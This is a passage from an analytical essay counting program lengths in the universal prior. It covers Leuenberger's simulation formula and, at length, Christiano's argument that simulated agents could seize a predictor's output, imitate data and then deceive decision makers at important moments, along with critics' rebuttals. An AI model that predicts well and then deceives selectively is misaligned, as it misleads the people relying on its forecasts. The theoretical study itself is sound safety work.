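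These examples have assumed that we can read a simulated planet as easily as a real one. Leuenberger's paper, first drafted in 2014, gives a formula that doesn't assume this. The paper revises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that if simulated humans greatly outnumber real ones, we are probably simulated. Let S be the set of mental states of all simulated humans in a universe's history, and R the same set for all real humans. In Leuenberger's version of Bostrom's reasoning, the probability of being simulated is |S| / (|S| + |R|), where |S| and |R| are the sizes of the two sets.

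Leuenberger objects that this gives every mental state the same weight. Let φ be the complete physical history of the universe. A program that extracts a mental state from φ may have to be much longer if the mind runs on a computer than if it runs on neurons. Leuenberger therefore defines a factor sdf (for "substrate dependent factor") for each set, which is the average probability that random bits form a program for extracting one of its members. The probability of being simulated becomes approximately

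|S| × sdf(S) / (|S| × sdf(S) + |R| × sdf(R)).

Suppose there are a thousand simulated mental states for every real one, but each takes 20 more bits to extract. Bostrom's reasoning would give a 99.9 percent probability that we are simulated. Under Leuenberger's formula, the simulated states together have 1,000/2^20 of the weight of the real ones, so the probability is about 0.1 percent.

Here the simulators live in the same universe as the people they simulate, so the difference in physics is zero and only the pointers matter. The formula doesn't give the simulators full credit for their numbers. The extraction probabilities of all mental states sum to at most 1, so if S grows without limit, sdf(S) must eventually fall. S is also a set, so a trillion exact duplicates of a mental state count as one member, and their only possible effect is to make that state easier to extract.

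Leuenberger's question also differs slightly from ours. We asked how the weight of one string, x, divides between two kinds of program, while his formula adds up the weights of many different strings. He expects simulators to take shortcuts, so most simulated mental states would differ slightly from every real one. Someone who knew their exact mental state and had enough computing power could then work out whether they were simulated. The formula gives a probability for people who can't do this.

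Leuenberger also mentions Eray Özkural's earlier estimate of 2^(−99000) for the simulation hypothesis, based on the complexity of the initial state of the agent who created the simulation. Leuenberger calls the approach "completely incorrect" without explaining why. One objection is that if the agent evolved in a universe with simple laws and a simple start, a program doesn't need to describe the agent separately.

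A later essay, *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness* (Leuenberger, 2021), is about how many more bits it takes to extract a simulated mind than an unsimulated one. Leuenberger imagines a philosopher in a room with a red door and a blue door. A scientist has scanned the philosopher's brain and is running a copy in a simulated room. The two talk by video, and neither can tell which of them is the copy. The original can earn a lot of money by leaving through the red door, but the copy will be tortured to death if it leaves that way.

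To calculate the odds, Leuenberger divides the shortest program for the philosopher's experience into four parts. The first computes the history of the universe, the second finds the right mind in it, the third translates the physical events there into a description of what the mind is computing, and the fourth turns this description into the experience. The first and last parts are practically the same for original and copy, and the second grows only with the logarithm of the number of minds, so most of the difference comes from the translation. For a brain, the program only has to follow the movements of electric charge, but for a copy it must also interpret currents in a chip as numbers, and those numbers as the shapes and voltages of neurons.

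If the program for the copy is δ bits longer, the odds in favour of being the original are 2^δ to 1, so a difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. Leuenberger expects the software to add far more complexity than 20 bits, so the philosopher takes the red door. He adds that the decision would be harder if the copy ran on specialised hardware that resembles a brain and needs no complicated software.

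The complexity of the software is probably a poor guide to δ, because the software is already part of the history the program has computed, and the program only needs to find it and use it. In the story, for example, the video link already turns the copy's numbers into a picture of a face. If our observations are a camera's recording, and the simulators store it in a standard format, reading it may take few extra bits. Leuenberger also relies on the coding theorem to justify looking only at the shortest program, but the theorem's constant could easily be more than 20 bits. His four parts identify what the bits are needed for without giving their number.

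### A ceiling on the advantage

We can't choose the numbers in the table independently, so the 60-bit lead in the last row doesn't show that the nested route can win by any amount if P′ is simple enough. If people in a simple universe often simulate our physics, that itself gives us a short description of our physics.

To make this precise, let R now be a rule that takes the history of P′, chooses one of the simulations in it at random and writes out the laws that it runs. R gets its random choices from the coin tosses that follow it on the input. Let s be the probability that the chosen simulation runs P. A description of P′ followed by R and the coin tosses then prints P with probability s. All the programs of this form for P together weigh about

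2^(−K(P′) − K(R)) × s.

By the coding theorem, P must have a program nearly as short as this weight implies. So

K(P) ≤ K(P′) + K(R) + log2(1/s) + c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the reference machine. This ceiling is an original derivation, not a published theorem.

Suppose that P′ takes 300 bits, R takes 60 and c is 20, and that one simulation in a million runs our physics, which adds about 20 bits. Then K(P), the length of the shortest description of our physics, is at most 300 + 60 + 20 + 20 = 400 bits, so it cannot be 500 bits under these assumptions.

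If the simulators run our whole universe, so that finding us inside it costs the same on both routes, the nested route's lead over the shortest description of our physics is at most

K(P) − K(P′) − log2(1/s) ≤ K(R) + c.

In the example, the lead is at most 80 bits. It may be smaller, because the program on the nested route also needs bits to find the simulations. The same limit holds for all the simpler universes together if one rule R works for all of them, because we can also choose the universe by coin tosses.

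A similar bound holds if the simulators run only our planet. R then has to write out the laws and the planet's location, and the bound applies to the shortest description of both together. Wyeth's argument that a pointer to our planet can't be much longer than the simulators' physics is an informal version of this. In both cases, a program can get a description of what to compute from the simulators and then compute it without them.

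The ceiling also explains why the participant's third assumption requires intelligent beings to compress our physics better than any algorithm simpler than their own physics. Suppose some algorithm A is shorter than P′ and picks out P just as often. A direct program could then use A to find our laws, and it would be shorter than the program that computes P′.

Intelligence gives less of an advantage here than in real life, because much of its value lies in finding answers quickly and the universal prior doesn't penalise long running times. A ten-line program that searches all possible laws for ones that allow chemistry does as well as a civilisation that discovers the same laws by insight. The simulators can do better only if they apply some standard that is hard to write down but that evolution in a simple universe produces anyway. Their idea of which worlds are worth simulating might be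 such a standard.

The shortest description of our physics, with which we compare the nested route, may itself use P′. In the example, the 400-bit program computes the simpler universe, copies our laws from a simulation there, and then runs those laws itself. Few people would call this a direct program, even though it doesn't read our observations off a simulation. So the ceiling doesn't guarantee any particular share of the weight to programs that are direct in the ordinary sense.

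We should therefore compare the nested route with the intended generator, the program that a physicist would write. If that program needs 500 bits for our laws, the nested route in the example leads by 500 − 300 − 20 = 180 bits, provided that every pointer into P′ reaches a simulation. The ceiling doesn't limit this lead, because the intended generator can be longer than the shortest program by any amount. We also can't measure that gap. As Schmidhuber notes, no algorithm can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so physicists can't expect to find the most compact description of our universe.

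## Counting the bits for simulated agents who choose the output

A civilisation in another world might also print our observations to deceive us. If its members wanted to influence someone who makes decisions with the universal prior, they could work out what that person has observed so far, make their world output the same data, and follow it with whatever they want the person to expect. Paul Christiano described this in a 2016 blog post, and most of the later debate about whether the prior is "malign" concerns his argument.

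### Christiano's argument

Christiano's example is a camera whose recording we use to make economically important predictions. The intended generator has to compute our physics, find this camera, and account for how it works and moves through space. That takes quite a few bits, so a shorter program may exist. He argues in five steps that agents could provide one.

1. Very short programs compute huge, lawful worlds in which agents evolve and gradually gain control of their surroundings. Christiano guesses that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can do this.
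2. Some of the agents work out that their physics is simple. They realise that their behaviour therefore affects the prior, and they want to influence people in other worlds who use it.
3. The agents can't see which part of their world the program reads as its output, but they can work out the simplest possibilities and take control of those places.
4. There they write data that resemble the strings on which important decisions depend.
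5. The programs containing these agents together outweigh the intended generators of those strings.

In a fuller 2021 version, the civilisation survives for an extremely long time and simulates vast numbers of other civilisations. It learns how they define their priors, what data they feed into them and which decisions they base on them.

An unlikely step in this story reduces the weight of the agents' programs surprisingly little. If only one civilisation in a thousand follows the plan, the penalty is about 10 bits. Christiano put the combined weight of these programs at more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior, leaving aside programs that do nothing interesting. He thought they were probably its largest component, perhaps by far, if somebody uses the prior for a meaningful decision.

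The simulated agents have to divide their share of the universal prior among all the strings they want to imitate. So although even a billionth of the prior is far more than the 2^(−500) that belongs to a single 500-bit program, we can't compare the two numbers directly.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that a program that predicts correctly and then deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because nobody has to write the deception into the program. The simulated agents decide on it themselves, so it adds bits only to the extent that some agents decide otherwise.

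### A weaker claim

The restated argument requires only that, for some strings, a program containing a reasoner is shorter than the intended generator. The case for this doesn't rely on evolution. Let S be a string that many civilisations want to predict, and let S′ be a string that begins like S but has a continuation that is very hard to generate naturally. If the intended generator of S′ takes 1,000 bits, a program that describes a reasoner and its goals could be shorter, say 300 bits. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight in the prior, so the reasoner can examine an enormous number of worlds, find people who are trying to predict S, and print S′ to mislead them.

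This makes it plausible that such strings exist, but we can't choose them. At most 2^300 strings have a 300-bit program. If there are close to 2^1000 candidates for S′, reasoners of this size can reach only a tiny fraction of them. The forum participant who restated the argument doubted that most strings are affected, and thought that agents don't quite dominate the prior. Christiano's argument about evolved agents is meant to extend the claim to ordinary data, such as a camera's recording.

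### Dividing the weight among important strings

A commenter objected that an agent aiming at a particular string S needs all the information in S, plus the bits that describe the agent. Another participant replied that it takes few bits to describe an agent produced by evolution, and that the agent then picks a target at random from the strings worth influencing. There may be far fewer such strings than strings of similar complexity.

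To see how much this saves, let J be the probability that coin tosses produce the intended generator of some important string. Let 2^(−a) be the probability that they produce a program whose agents imitate important strings. Suppose that the agents choose their targets in proportion to the weights of the intended generators. If the intended generator of a string takes g bits, the string gets a weight of 2^(−g) from that generator and 2^(−a) × 2^(−g)/J from the agents. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

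lead of the agents = log2(1/J) − a.

The length g has dropped out. Agents who choose their targets this way outweigh the intended generators of all the important strings or of none. (The formula is an original derivation, and it gives the agents the benefit of knowing all the weights.)

The participant who defended the agents supposed, as an example, that one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing. If we measure that fraction by weight, J is about 10^(−15) and the saving is about 50 bits, so the agents win if a is less than 50.

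In his essay, Mark Xu estimates two of the factors that make J small. The agents only care about people whose reference machine makes the agents' own world simple, and Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine. He also supposes that about one decision in a thousand is important. Together these factors save the agents 30 to 40 bits. Xu suggests that a user of the prior could remove the larger factor by using very detailed historical data to choose the machine. The agents would then need a lot of resources to work out which machine to aim at.

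One objection to any saving of this kind is that if predicting S is useful to many people, there should be a simple reason, which a program could use to find S without any agents. The participant who gave the example replied that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, only more important. To pick it out by its importance, a program would need a definition of "people's predictions about this string, made with this prior, matter a great deal", and would have to refer to whichever prior those people use. The participant agreed that the result depends entirely on the constants.

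We call a program that finds important data in this way a selection program. It runs many worlds, looks for data that matter to decision makers, and prints one of the strings it finds, choosing in proportion to weight. By the same reasoning, if the selection program takes d bits, its lead over the intended generator is log2(1/J) − d. The agents' lead over the selection program is therefore d − a, which we can estimate without knowing how rare important strings are.

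If the selection program gets the most weight, no agent chooses what we observe. But our universe would still be embedded in a larger program, which runs it among many others and copies out the camera's recording.

### Sixteen bytes for a civilisation

Xu also estimates the bits needed for the agents' world, using Conway's Game of Life as the example. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented the game in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. Xu uses the 6-byte version because agents can concentrate on users whose reference machine suits them. He reports a friend's view that this version contains only about 4 bytes of information. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 bytes for the rule that reads the output. He rounds the total to about 16 bytes and gives a range of 10 to 1,000.

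The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. In the Game of Life, the smallest pattern that grows forever has 10 cells, and in a variant of the game, a pattern of 12 cells copies itself. We can't tell from these facts whether any of the 2^64 patterns in the square leads to intelligent life. Xu says he isn't an expert and this is only his opinion.

Xu then compares the 16 bytes with our observations. These must contain at least a megabyte of raw information to show that somebody is using the prior, on a particular machine, for an important decision. He concludes that the remaining programs are at least a million bytes long, which leaves ample room for agents. This doesn't follow, since a short program can print a very long string. Xu concedes that the reasoning has some problems of order.

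In our formula, 16 bytes make *a* at least 128 bits, not counting the bits for the agents' decision to interfere. Xu's two factors offset at most 40 bits, so on those numbers the agents would trail the intended generator by about 90 bits. But *J* is also small because many programs don't simulate a universe and many universes contain no observers. Xu mentions these facts without quantifying them, and they could easily account for more than 90 bits.

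### A critic's estimates

In 2021 a critic of Christiano's argument estimated the bits for each step and compared them with the bits for a selection program. The critic gave each range in the table a 50% chance of containing the estimate they would reach after an hour of careful work.

| What the program needs | Estimate in bits | 50% range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
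| The agents guess well how the output is read | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| **All five** | **96, later 81** | |
| A selection program instead | 30 | 18–100 |

With these estimates, the selection program leads the agents' programs by 66 bits, or by 51 after the critic's revision. Even a 51-bit lead gives it about 2 × 10^15 times their weight. If one string in a quadrillion matters, the selection program also leads the intended generator by 20 bits, while the agents' programs trail the intended generator by 46 bits, or by 31 after the revision.

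The ranges still overlap. The lower ends for the agents add up to 47 bits, or 44 after the revision, and the selection program might need as many as 100. However, the critic said that the ranges were fairly correlated. If every estimate were at its lower end, the selection program would still be at least 26 bits shorter, and the gap would be larger if every estimate were at its upper end. The agents need fewer bits overall only if their steps take few bits while the selection program takes many.

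Christiano questioned several of the numbers. The two decisions together take 20 bits, which implies that only one civilisation in a million decides to influence the prior this way. He found that surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also saw no reason to separate the decisions, since anyone who wanted to influence predictions would imitate the data first and deceive later. The critic thought that 31 out of 32 civilisations that tried to control their output would do so only to survive, fearing that someone would switch off their world if it printed the wrong bits.

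His more important reply was that the first three rows are unnecessary. A program could run many worlds, as a selection program does, but look for signals that agents deliberately built for such a program to find. This would also remove most of the fourth row, because a search for deliberate signals already selects the worlds where agents want to communicate. Christiano thought for any program that looks for important data, there would be an obviously simpler one that looks for something agents could build.

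The critic replied that the program would also have to decide which signals take precedence and how to turn them into bits. Nobody in the exchange wrote either program, but as a first guess the critic put the two searches within 8 to 15 bits of each other. A difference of that size can decide which program gets more weight. If the search for signals takes 20 bits and the decision to deceive takes 5, the agents need 25 bits and get 32 times the weight of the 30-bit selection program. If the search for signals takes 40 bits instead, the agents need 45 bits and the selection program gets about 33,000 times their weight.

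Christiano also argued that the agents can give up less in their own world by interfering only occasionally. If they interfere with a probability of 1%, they lose about 7 bits of weight but reduce what they expect to give up by 99%. The critic compared this to buying a pair of shoes with a probability of 1%, which reduces the expected spending and the expected number of shoes by the same proportion.

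The comparison fails if the agents start with a large lead. If their programs have 1,000 times the weight of the intended generator, and nothing else predicts the data, they hold 99.9% of the total weight. They still hold 99.8% if they act half the time, and 91% if they act 1% of the time. But if the agents and the intended generator start out equal, acting 1% of the time leaves the agents with only about 1%. Agents who already dominate can therefore randomise and keep most of their share, but randomising can't make agents dominant.

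### Guessing how the world is read

The critic's most general objection was that the agents cannot learn how their behaviour affects the output. A Turing machine can compute a world on its work tapes and print on a separate output tape that it never reads. Nothing that happens in the world then depends on what has been printed. The printing rules are also independent of the world's rules. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, there is an equally probable machine that prints a 0.

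The critic gave an example with 80 printing instructions, each of which can print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. There are 3^80 possible sets of instructions, so singling one out would take about 127 bits. Agents who knew everything else about their world would still have no evidence about which set was the real one, however intelligent they were.

In the simplest case of this objection, the agents don't know whether the machine prints their signals correctly or swaps every 0 with a 1. Suppose they want somebody who has seen x to expect a 1, so they write x followed by a 1. Half the machines print that. The other half print the opposite of every bit, so the first bit contradicts the data and rules them out. Every machine that fits the data therefore prints a 1 after x. The agents lose one bit of weight because half the machines are ruled out, but a program that reads a camera loses one bit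 for the same reason.

The symmetry prevents the agents from making a string's first bit more likely to be a 1, as Christiano accepted. They can influence someone only if they know what data that person already has.

The same reasoning applies to the other printing instructions. The agents don't have to find out which machine they are in, because the same world appears in many machines and they behave the same way in all of them. The relevant quantity is the total probability of the printing rules that read something they control. Christiano used 2^(−1000) as an arbitrary figure for the rules that read one particular camera. If the agents control 1,000 other places, each read with probability 2^(−900), their total is about 2^(−890). This gives them a 110-bit advantage over the camera, even if they have learned nothing about the output tape.

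These numbers are made up, but there is good reason to expect the agents to have an advantage here. The camera's data are magnetised spots on a disk moving through space with the Earth, and whoever built the camera gave no thought to programs that might read those data. The agents can choose places that a simple rule would find. Christiano suggests the highest-energy events in the universe or the arrangement of huge clumps of matter, and the agents could use many such places at once. He acknowledges that the camera has the advantage of existing earlier, in a world where less is going on. The agents must also divide their weight among many targets, so a lead over the camera at this stage doesn't mean they come out ahead overall.

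Timing is a separate difficulty, because a program that reads a cell in the Game of Life from the first step will have printed a great deal before any agents exist. The critic adds 18 bits for this in the second row of the table. The intended generator also has to wait until somebody builds the camera, so both programs need a rule for when to begin. Xu points out that some very large numbers have short descriptions, so a late start can be specified in few bits. The program could also wait for a short pattern that would hardly ever occur naturally, which would let the agents take as long as they liked before producing it.

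The agents may also be too slow for some channels, such as a cell that the program reads at every step. Xu replies that they could calculate the whole message before broadcasting it, or use a slower channel if their physics makes this impossible.

### Simulating people who use the prior

In 2024 another critic pointed out that agents in a computable world can't simulate anyone who uses the universal prior, because no program can compute it. They can only simulate people who use an approximation. It is unclear whether agents who know what would influence the approximation also know what would influence the prior.

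The approximation would have to include programs like the one that computes the agents' own world, so the agents would be simulating a world that contains a simulation of them. The inner copy must run more slowly, because the agents also have to simulate a lot of irrelevant matter. If each step of the copy takes a thousand steps of their own world, after a million steps they have seen at most their own first thousand steps. By the time they see somebody reading their output, that event is far in their past and they can no longer change what they wrote.

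This lag needn't prevent the agents from learning what the camera recorded before anyone used the prior. Until then, nothing in the camera's world depends on their output, so they can simulate it like any other computable world. Later data are harder to learn because they depend on decisions someone made using the prior.

One reply to the critic was that we can often influence a choice without simulating it. An expert competing with nine others to advise a government can guess how officials will judge them without creating a copy of the government. Chess programs also use crude models of their opponents, and some play quite well while treating all moves beyond a certain depth as random.

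The critic answered that a small error can have a large effect. In a model of air flowing past a wing, leaving out the thin layer of air next to the surface gives the wrong forces, however thin the layer is. A system that contains approximations of itself could go wrong in a similar way, with the errors growing at each level.

Some participants tried to avoid the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that gives consistent probabilities even for programs that consult it. Consistency can make the oracle's answers useless. If a civilisation always does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the only consistent prediction is a coin toss. But if only two of 2^100 possible messages are consistent, a civilisation that settles on one of them has conveyed 99 bits. The participants agreed that they needed a formal model, but none supplied one.

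The critic also wondered why agents would try to influence the prior at all. If they are trying to work out what kind of world they live in, they are as vulnerable to deception as everybody else. They might all do better if nobody tried it, and civilisations that reason alike could reach that conclusion independently. Xu considers a related case where everyone distrusts the prior, so nobody uses it and nobody has a reason to influence it. He notes that this fails if some universes start using the prior before anyone there notices the problem.

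### Who accepts the argument

In 2021 Christiano still thought that the comparison of bits strongly favoured the agents. He was less sure whether advanced civilisations would have a motive to interfere. Nobody runs all the programs in the prior. A person who uses it only reasons about what the programs would do, so the agents can influence that person only if the reasoning correctly reflects the agents' choices. The agents would lose some bits if only a few civilisations found this influence a good enough reason to act, and the argument would fail if none did.

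Xu thinks it likely that agents control a considerable fraction of the prior once we condition on an important decision. The 2021 critic denies that they control most of it. The 2024 critic found the usual presentations of the argument confusing, but came to accept one possible case, in which agents exploit people who rely on the prior naively. That critic and another participant thought it at least possible that nobody tampers with the prior in the end.

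Cole Wyeth, the AIXI researcher, used to think that if the universal prior gives a high probability to our being in a simulation, we should take the possibility seriously, so there is no attack. He partly changed his mind after conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he concluded that the prior does make a kind of mistake. It gives no preference to data that reach a predictor inside the world, although we know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it. This is why simulators who care only about decision makers save bits on the pointer.

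Wyeth compares the argument to a case for intelligent design in which someone reasons that it is surprising that you are a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being created the universe and cares about you. He also lists many conditions the argument requires.

| Condition | Reason or difficulty |
|---|---|
| The agents' world is simple to compute | Otherwise it has little weight |
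| Intelligent life evolves there | If the program must define intelligence, it could use the definition to find the predictor directly |
| It evolves fairly early | A pointer to a very late time may be long |
| The agents care a great deal about worlds they can't physically affect | Wyeth suspects that this is a philosophical mistake |
| They have plenty of computing power | They need to run many simulations |
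| They coordinate with rivals if necessary | Rival civilisations may be unable to compute what the others will do |
| The predictor's world is computable, and preferably simple | Otherwise the agents need far more simulations to include it |
| The predictor can reason about the agents | It can probably do so only approximately |

A long list of conditions is less damaging here than in an ordinary argument. If each of the eight had an independent probability of 10%, together they would reduce the agents' lead by about 27 bits, enough to eliminate a lead of 20 bits but not one of 50. However, a condition that no civilisation meets would defeat the argument. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, partly because the agents don't start with a drastic lead and their weight falls over time.

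The condition about rivals affects what the agents achieve more than how much of the prior they hold. Agents with opposite goals might cancel each other's influence on the next bit. But they would all have imitated the data up to that point, so their programs would still count towards the agents' share of m(x). Xu suggests that rivals could also take turns. If 100 equally influential civilisations each acted with 1% probability, each could expect a hundredth of the benefits.

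### Studying the distribution of simulators

Most of these conditions concern the kinds of civilisation that simple laws produce. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes a field called "metacosmology" to study them. It would examine which simple laws lead to intelligent life, what the resulting minds want, how their civilisations develop and what resources they have. The aim would be a probability distribution over specific hypotheses about who might be simulating us, which would help to determine both a and J in our formula.

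Kosoy warns that this knowledge could be dangerous, because somebody who understood potential simulators well enough might give in to their threats. People who studied the subject would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. In principle, the results could also help AI designers construct an "atheist prior" that excludes simulations, though Kosoy expects this to be very difficult.

In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy argues that the problem extends beyond the universal prior. She expects it in any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. Such hypotheses need "bridge rules", which say how physical events produce the data a particular observer receives. Simulators can target that observer and write the observations in the simplest place they control, which makes the bridge rules much shorter.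 Kosoy thinks this gives the simulators an astronomical advantage.

Her bridge rules do the same job as our pointers, so the advantage depends on how many observers the simulators target. If they save 200 bits on the bridge rules but spread their weight evenly over 2^150 observers, they keep a 50-bit advantage. She believes infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory she developed with Appel, would remove the advantage because it doesn't need bridge rules. A participant in the discussion objected that simulators gain in other ways too. Removing one advantage helps only if the simulators' remaining advantage is small, say under 30 bits, because above that they still hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight.

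Another reviewer of Xu's essay asks more directly for the missing numbers, namely how many worlds full of agents have programs shorter than some length, and how many people who use the prior have programs shorter than some other length. The reviewer adds that these might be the same programs, since both groups need a universe that allows enormous computations. In that case, simpler physics would give the agents no advantage, and any advantage would have to come from how easily a program can find and read what they write.

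## Updating the share on observations, and what it says about being simulated

A program that has printed our observations correctly so far may get the next one wrong. We then eliminate it, and the surviving programs keep their relative weights. Observations can therefore lower the share of simulated worlds only when simulations depart from what the direct programs predict.

Suppose that in every simulation of our history, somebody intervenes at exactly one of 100 moments, each equally likely. The direct programs predict no interventions. After t moments without an intervention, the direct programs keep all their weight and the simulated programs keep a fraction 1 − t/100 of theirs. The table shows the result when both groups start with equal weight and when the simulated programs start with 1,000 times as much.

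| Quiet moments so far | Simulated share, equal start | Chance of intervention next | Simulated share, 1,000 to 1 start | Chance of intervention next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% | 99.9% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 33% | 0.7% | 99.8% | 2.0% |
| 90 | 9.1% | 0.9% | 99.0% | 9.9% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 91% | 91% |
| 100 | 0% | none | 0% | none |

The simulated share falls in both cases, but the chance of an intervention at the next moment rises. Each moment has the same weight, and the total shrinks as moments pass without an intervention, so the next moment's weight is a larger part of what remains. With starting odds of 1,000 to 1, if nothing has happened before the last moment, the predictor assigns a 91% probability to an intervention at that moment. If nothing happens then either, the simulated share drops to zero.

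Some simulators might never intervene. If a tenth of the simulated weight belongs to them, no data can remove that tenth, and the simulated share settles at 9% from an equal start and at 99% from the other start.

In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, two participants disagreed over whether experience corrects a prior that gives simulations too much weight. One thought it should, and the other answered that it can't because nobody can distinguish the simulations from the real world. This is true of simulations in which nobody intervenes, but the first participant had in mind simulators who promise a reward. Someone who does what they want and receives nothing has evidence against such simulators. Threats may remain credible longer, since nothing is supposed to happen to a person who obeys. The second participant added that evidence about a promise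 may come too late if the simulators ask for something irreversible first.

### What the error bound allows

People who trust the universal prior as a predictor often cite Solomonoff's bound on its total error. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, considers such results strong enough to say that sequence prediction has a universally optimal solution.

Suppose the data come from a computable probability distribution μ, and K(μ) is the length of its shortest description. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, states the theorem behind the bound, which is that

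M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) for every string x.

This gives the familiar limit on a mixture's total loss: M loses at most K(μ) bits more than μ. Whenever the probabilities that M and μ give to the next bit differ by d, M loses on average at least 2.9 × d² bits more than μ at that step. The expected total of d² over all steps is therefore at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 × K(μ),

even if the sequence never ends. For a μ of 500 bits, the squared differences add up to at most about 173.

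If μ predicts every bit with certainty, M gives the correct bit a probability below one half fewer than 500 times, because each such error adds more than one bit to its loss. In a record of a billion bits, that is less than one error in two million. But the errors could all fall on the moments that matter most to us, because the bound doesn't limit when they occur.

One commenter relied on this bound. Another objected that a program with its own goals can predict well on average and still choose when to be wrong, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bound rules this out.

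The weight of such programs limits how many errors they can cause. Suppose simulations have 1,000 times the weight of the direct programs, which predict every bit correctly. The predictor favours the wrong bit only if programs with more than half of the remaining weight print it, and observing the correct bit then eliminates those programs. The total weight starts at 1,001 times that of the direct programs and falls by more than half with each error. It can't fall below the weight of the direct programs, so the simulations can cause at most nine errors. If they all printed the wrong bit at once, the predictor would give the correct bit a probability of only 0.1%. A lead of 60 bits would allow up to 60 errors.

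The bound also covers only predictions that we test. If we ask what would happen after each of two actions and then take one, we never learn whether the prediction for the other was right. The same participant pointed out that a program could keep all its weight while giving false predictions about actions that we are unlikely to choose.

### Simulators who start again

Wyeth argues that simulations with interventions lose weight as time passes. He treats all the simulations with the same physics as one hypothesis, in which the moment of the intervention is uncertain. A program has to specify that moment, so moments with short descriptions get more weight. Only 1,023 strings are shorter than 10 bits, so among the first million moments, at most about one in a thousand can have a description that short. The likely moments so become rare, and a predictor that has passed enough of them without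 seeing an intervention should conclude that nobody will intervene. Wyeth concedes that this could take many years.

Wei Dai had described a way for the simulators to avoid this loss. Once a simulation has departed from the real history, they can stop it and use the same computers to run a new one starting from the unaltered history. He concludes that the combined weight of the simulations doesn't fall relative to the real world, however long we go without seeing an intervention. Another commenter suggested that a later civilisation in our own universe could reuse the records of what we gave our predictor.

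Restarting cannot replenish the weight, however. Every program that prints the first 1,001 bits of our record also prints the first 1,000, so the total weight of the simulated programs that fit the record can never increase. A direct program that predicts every bit keeps its weight, so the ratio between them can only fall or stay the same. (If our physics is random and the direct program has the right probabilities, the ratio may rise for a while by luck, but its expected value never does.)

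The programs that point to restarted simulations were in the prior from the beginning. If the simulators restart after each of 100 moments, and a program is equally likely to point to any of the 100 simulations, we get exactly the numbers in the table. Wei Dai's conclusion would follow if we counted the simulations running at a given time, since that number can stay constant. But a program also has to specify which simulation it reads, and specifying a later one generally takes more bits.

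The decline can still be extremely slow. Suppose the intervention comes at moment t with probability 1/(t(t+1)), so that 1/(t+1) of the simulated weight remains after t moments without an intervention. Simulations that start with a 60-bit lead then keep some of it for about 2^60 moments, or 37 billion years at one moment per second.

If each moment gets a weight of 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of its shortest description, the decline is slower still. We can describe the moment 2^1000 in about 20 bits plus a constant. An intervention at that moment therefore holds about a millionth of the simulated weight, up to a constant factor, and nobody could wait long enough to rule it out. Wyeth is right about the limit, but waiting offers little protection against simulators with a large lead.

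### A predictor inside the prior

The comments on Wyeth's post also discuss programs that predict by comparing many other programs, as the universal prior does. Such a program could have its own preferences. One participant thought a search through a huge space of programs would plausibly find one of these predictors. The commenters were discussing a prior with a limit on running time, but the question also arises without one. Another participant replied that a general predictor running a program P is "pretty much never" the shortest way to implement P. The first answered that a moderately complex world can easily take more bits to describe than many kinds of predictor.

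There is one case that we can solve exactly. Write the universal prior as a mixture,

ξ(x) = Σ w_j × ν_j(x),

where the ν_j are the hypotheses it averages over and the w_j are their prior weights. After the data x, the hypothesis ν_j has weight

w_j × ν_j(x) / ξ(x).

Müller uses this formula to explain how one hypothesis can come to dominate the others. But, as we saw earlier, ξ is itself one of the ν_j. For that component, ν_j(x)/ξ(x) is always 1, so its weight after any data is exactly its prior weight. If the mixture starts by giving a copy of itself a weight of 2^(−100), the copy still has 2^(−100) after a trillion observations. (This is an original derivation, though it is so short that others have probably noticed it.)

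The copy can't gain weight because it never predicts better than the mixture. A modified copy could imitate ξ until a chosen moment and then predict anything. If its prior weight is 2^(−110), it still has that weight at that moment, so it can change the probability of the next bit by at most 2^(−110). A hidden predictor can gain influence only by first predicting better than the whole mixture.

This also explains why a short description isn't enough. Suppose our world takes 500 bits to describe and a general predictor takes 100. Before any data, the predictor has 2^400 times the weight of the program for our world. But the predictor's description doesn't specify our world, so it has to learn that from the data, and it loses bits by predicting badly until it does. If its prior also gives our world a weight of 2^(−500), it loses about 500 bits. It then trails the program for our world by about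 100 bits, the length of its description.

A predictor can do better if its prior suits our world. If it gives our world a weight of 2^(−300), it uses 100 bits for its description and loses 300 while learning. The total is 400 bits, which puts it 100 bits ahead of the 500-bit program. But we could then write our world directly in the predictor's programming language. That program would need about 100 + 300 bits, plus a constant, and it wouldn't search. So the claim that running P inside a predictor is almost never the shortest route is correct up to a constant, but the constant is large enough to matter when comparing shares. The reply is right that predictors can be shorter than worlds, but length alone doesn't let them dominate once the data have identified the world.

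As with the ceiling on simulated universes, a predictor may still outweigh the program that a physicist would write.

### Whether we need the universal prior to worry

Even if we knew the simulated share for our own record, we would still have to decide whether it was the probability that we are simulated. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the worry about simulators does not depend on the universal prior. He imagines an honest AI system, the Oracle, that predicts what people will observe. A government asks it whether, in ten years, the President will approve of having gone to war with neighbouring aliens or of having accepted their demands.

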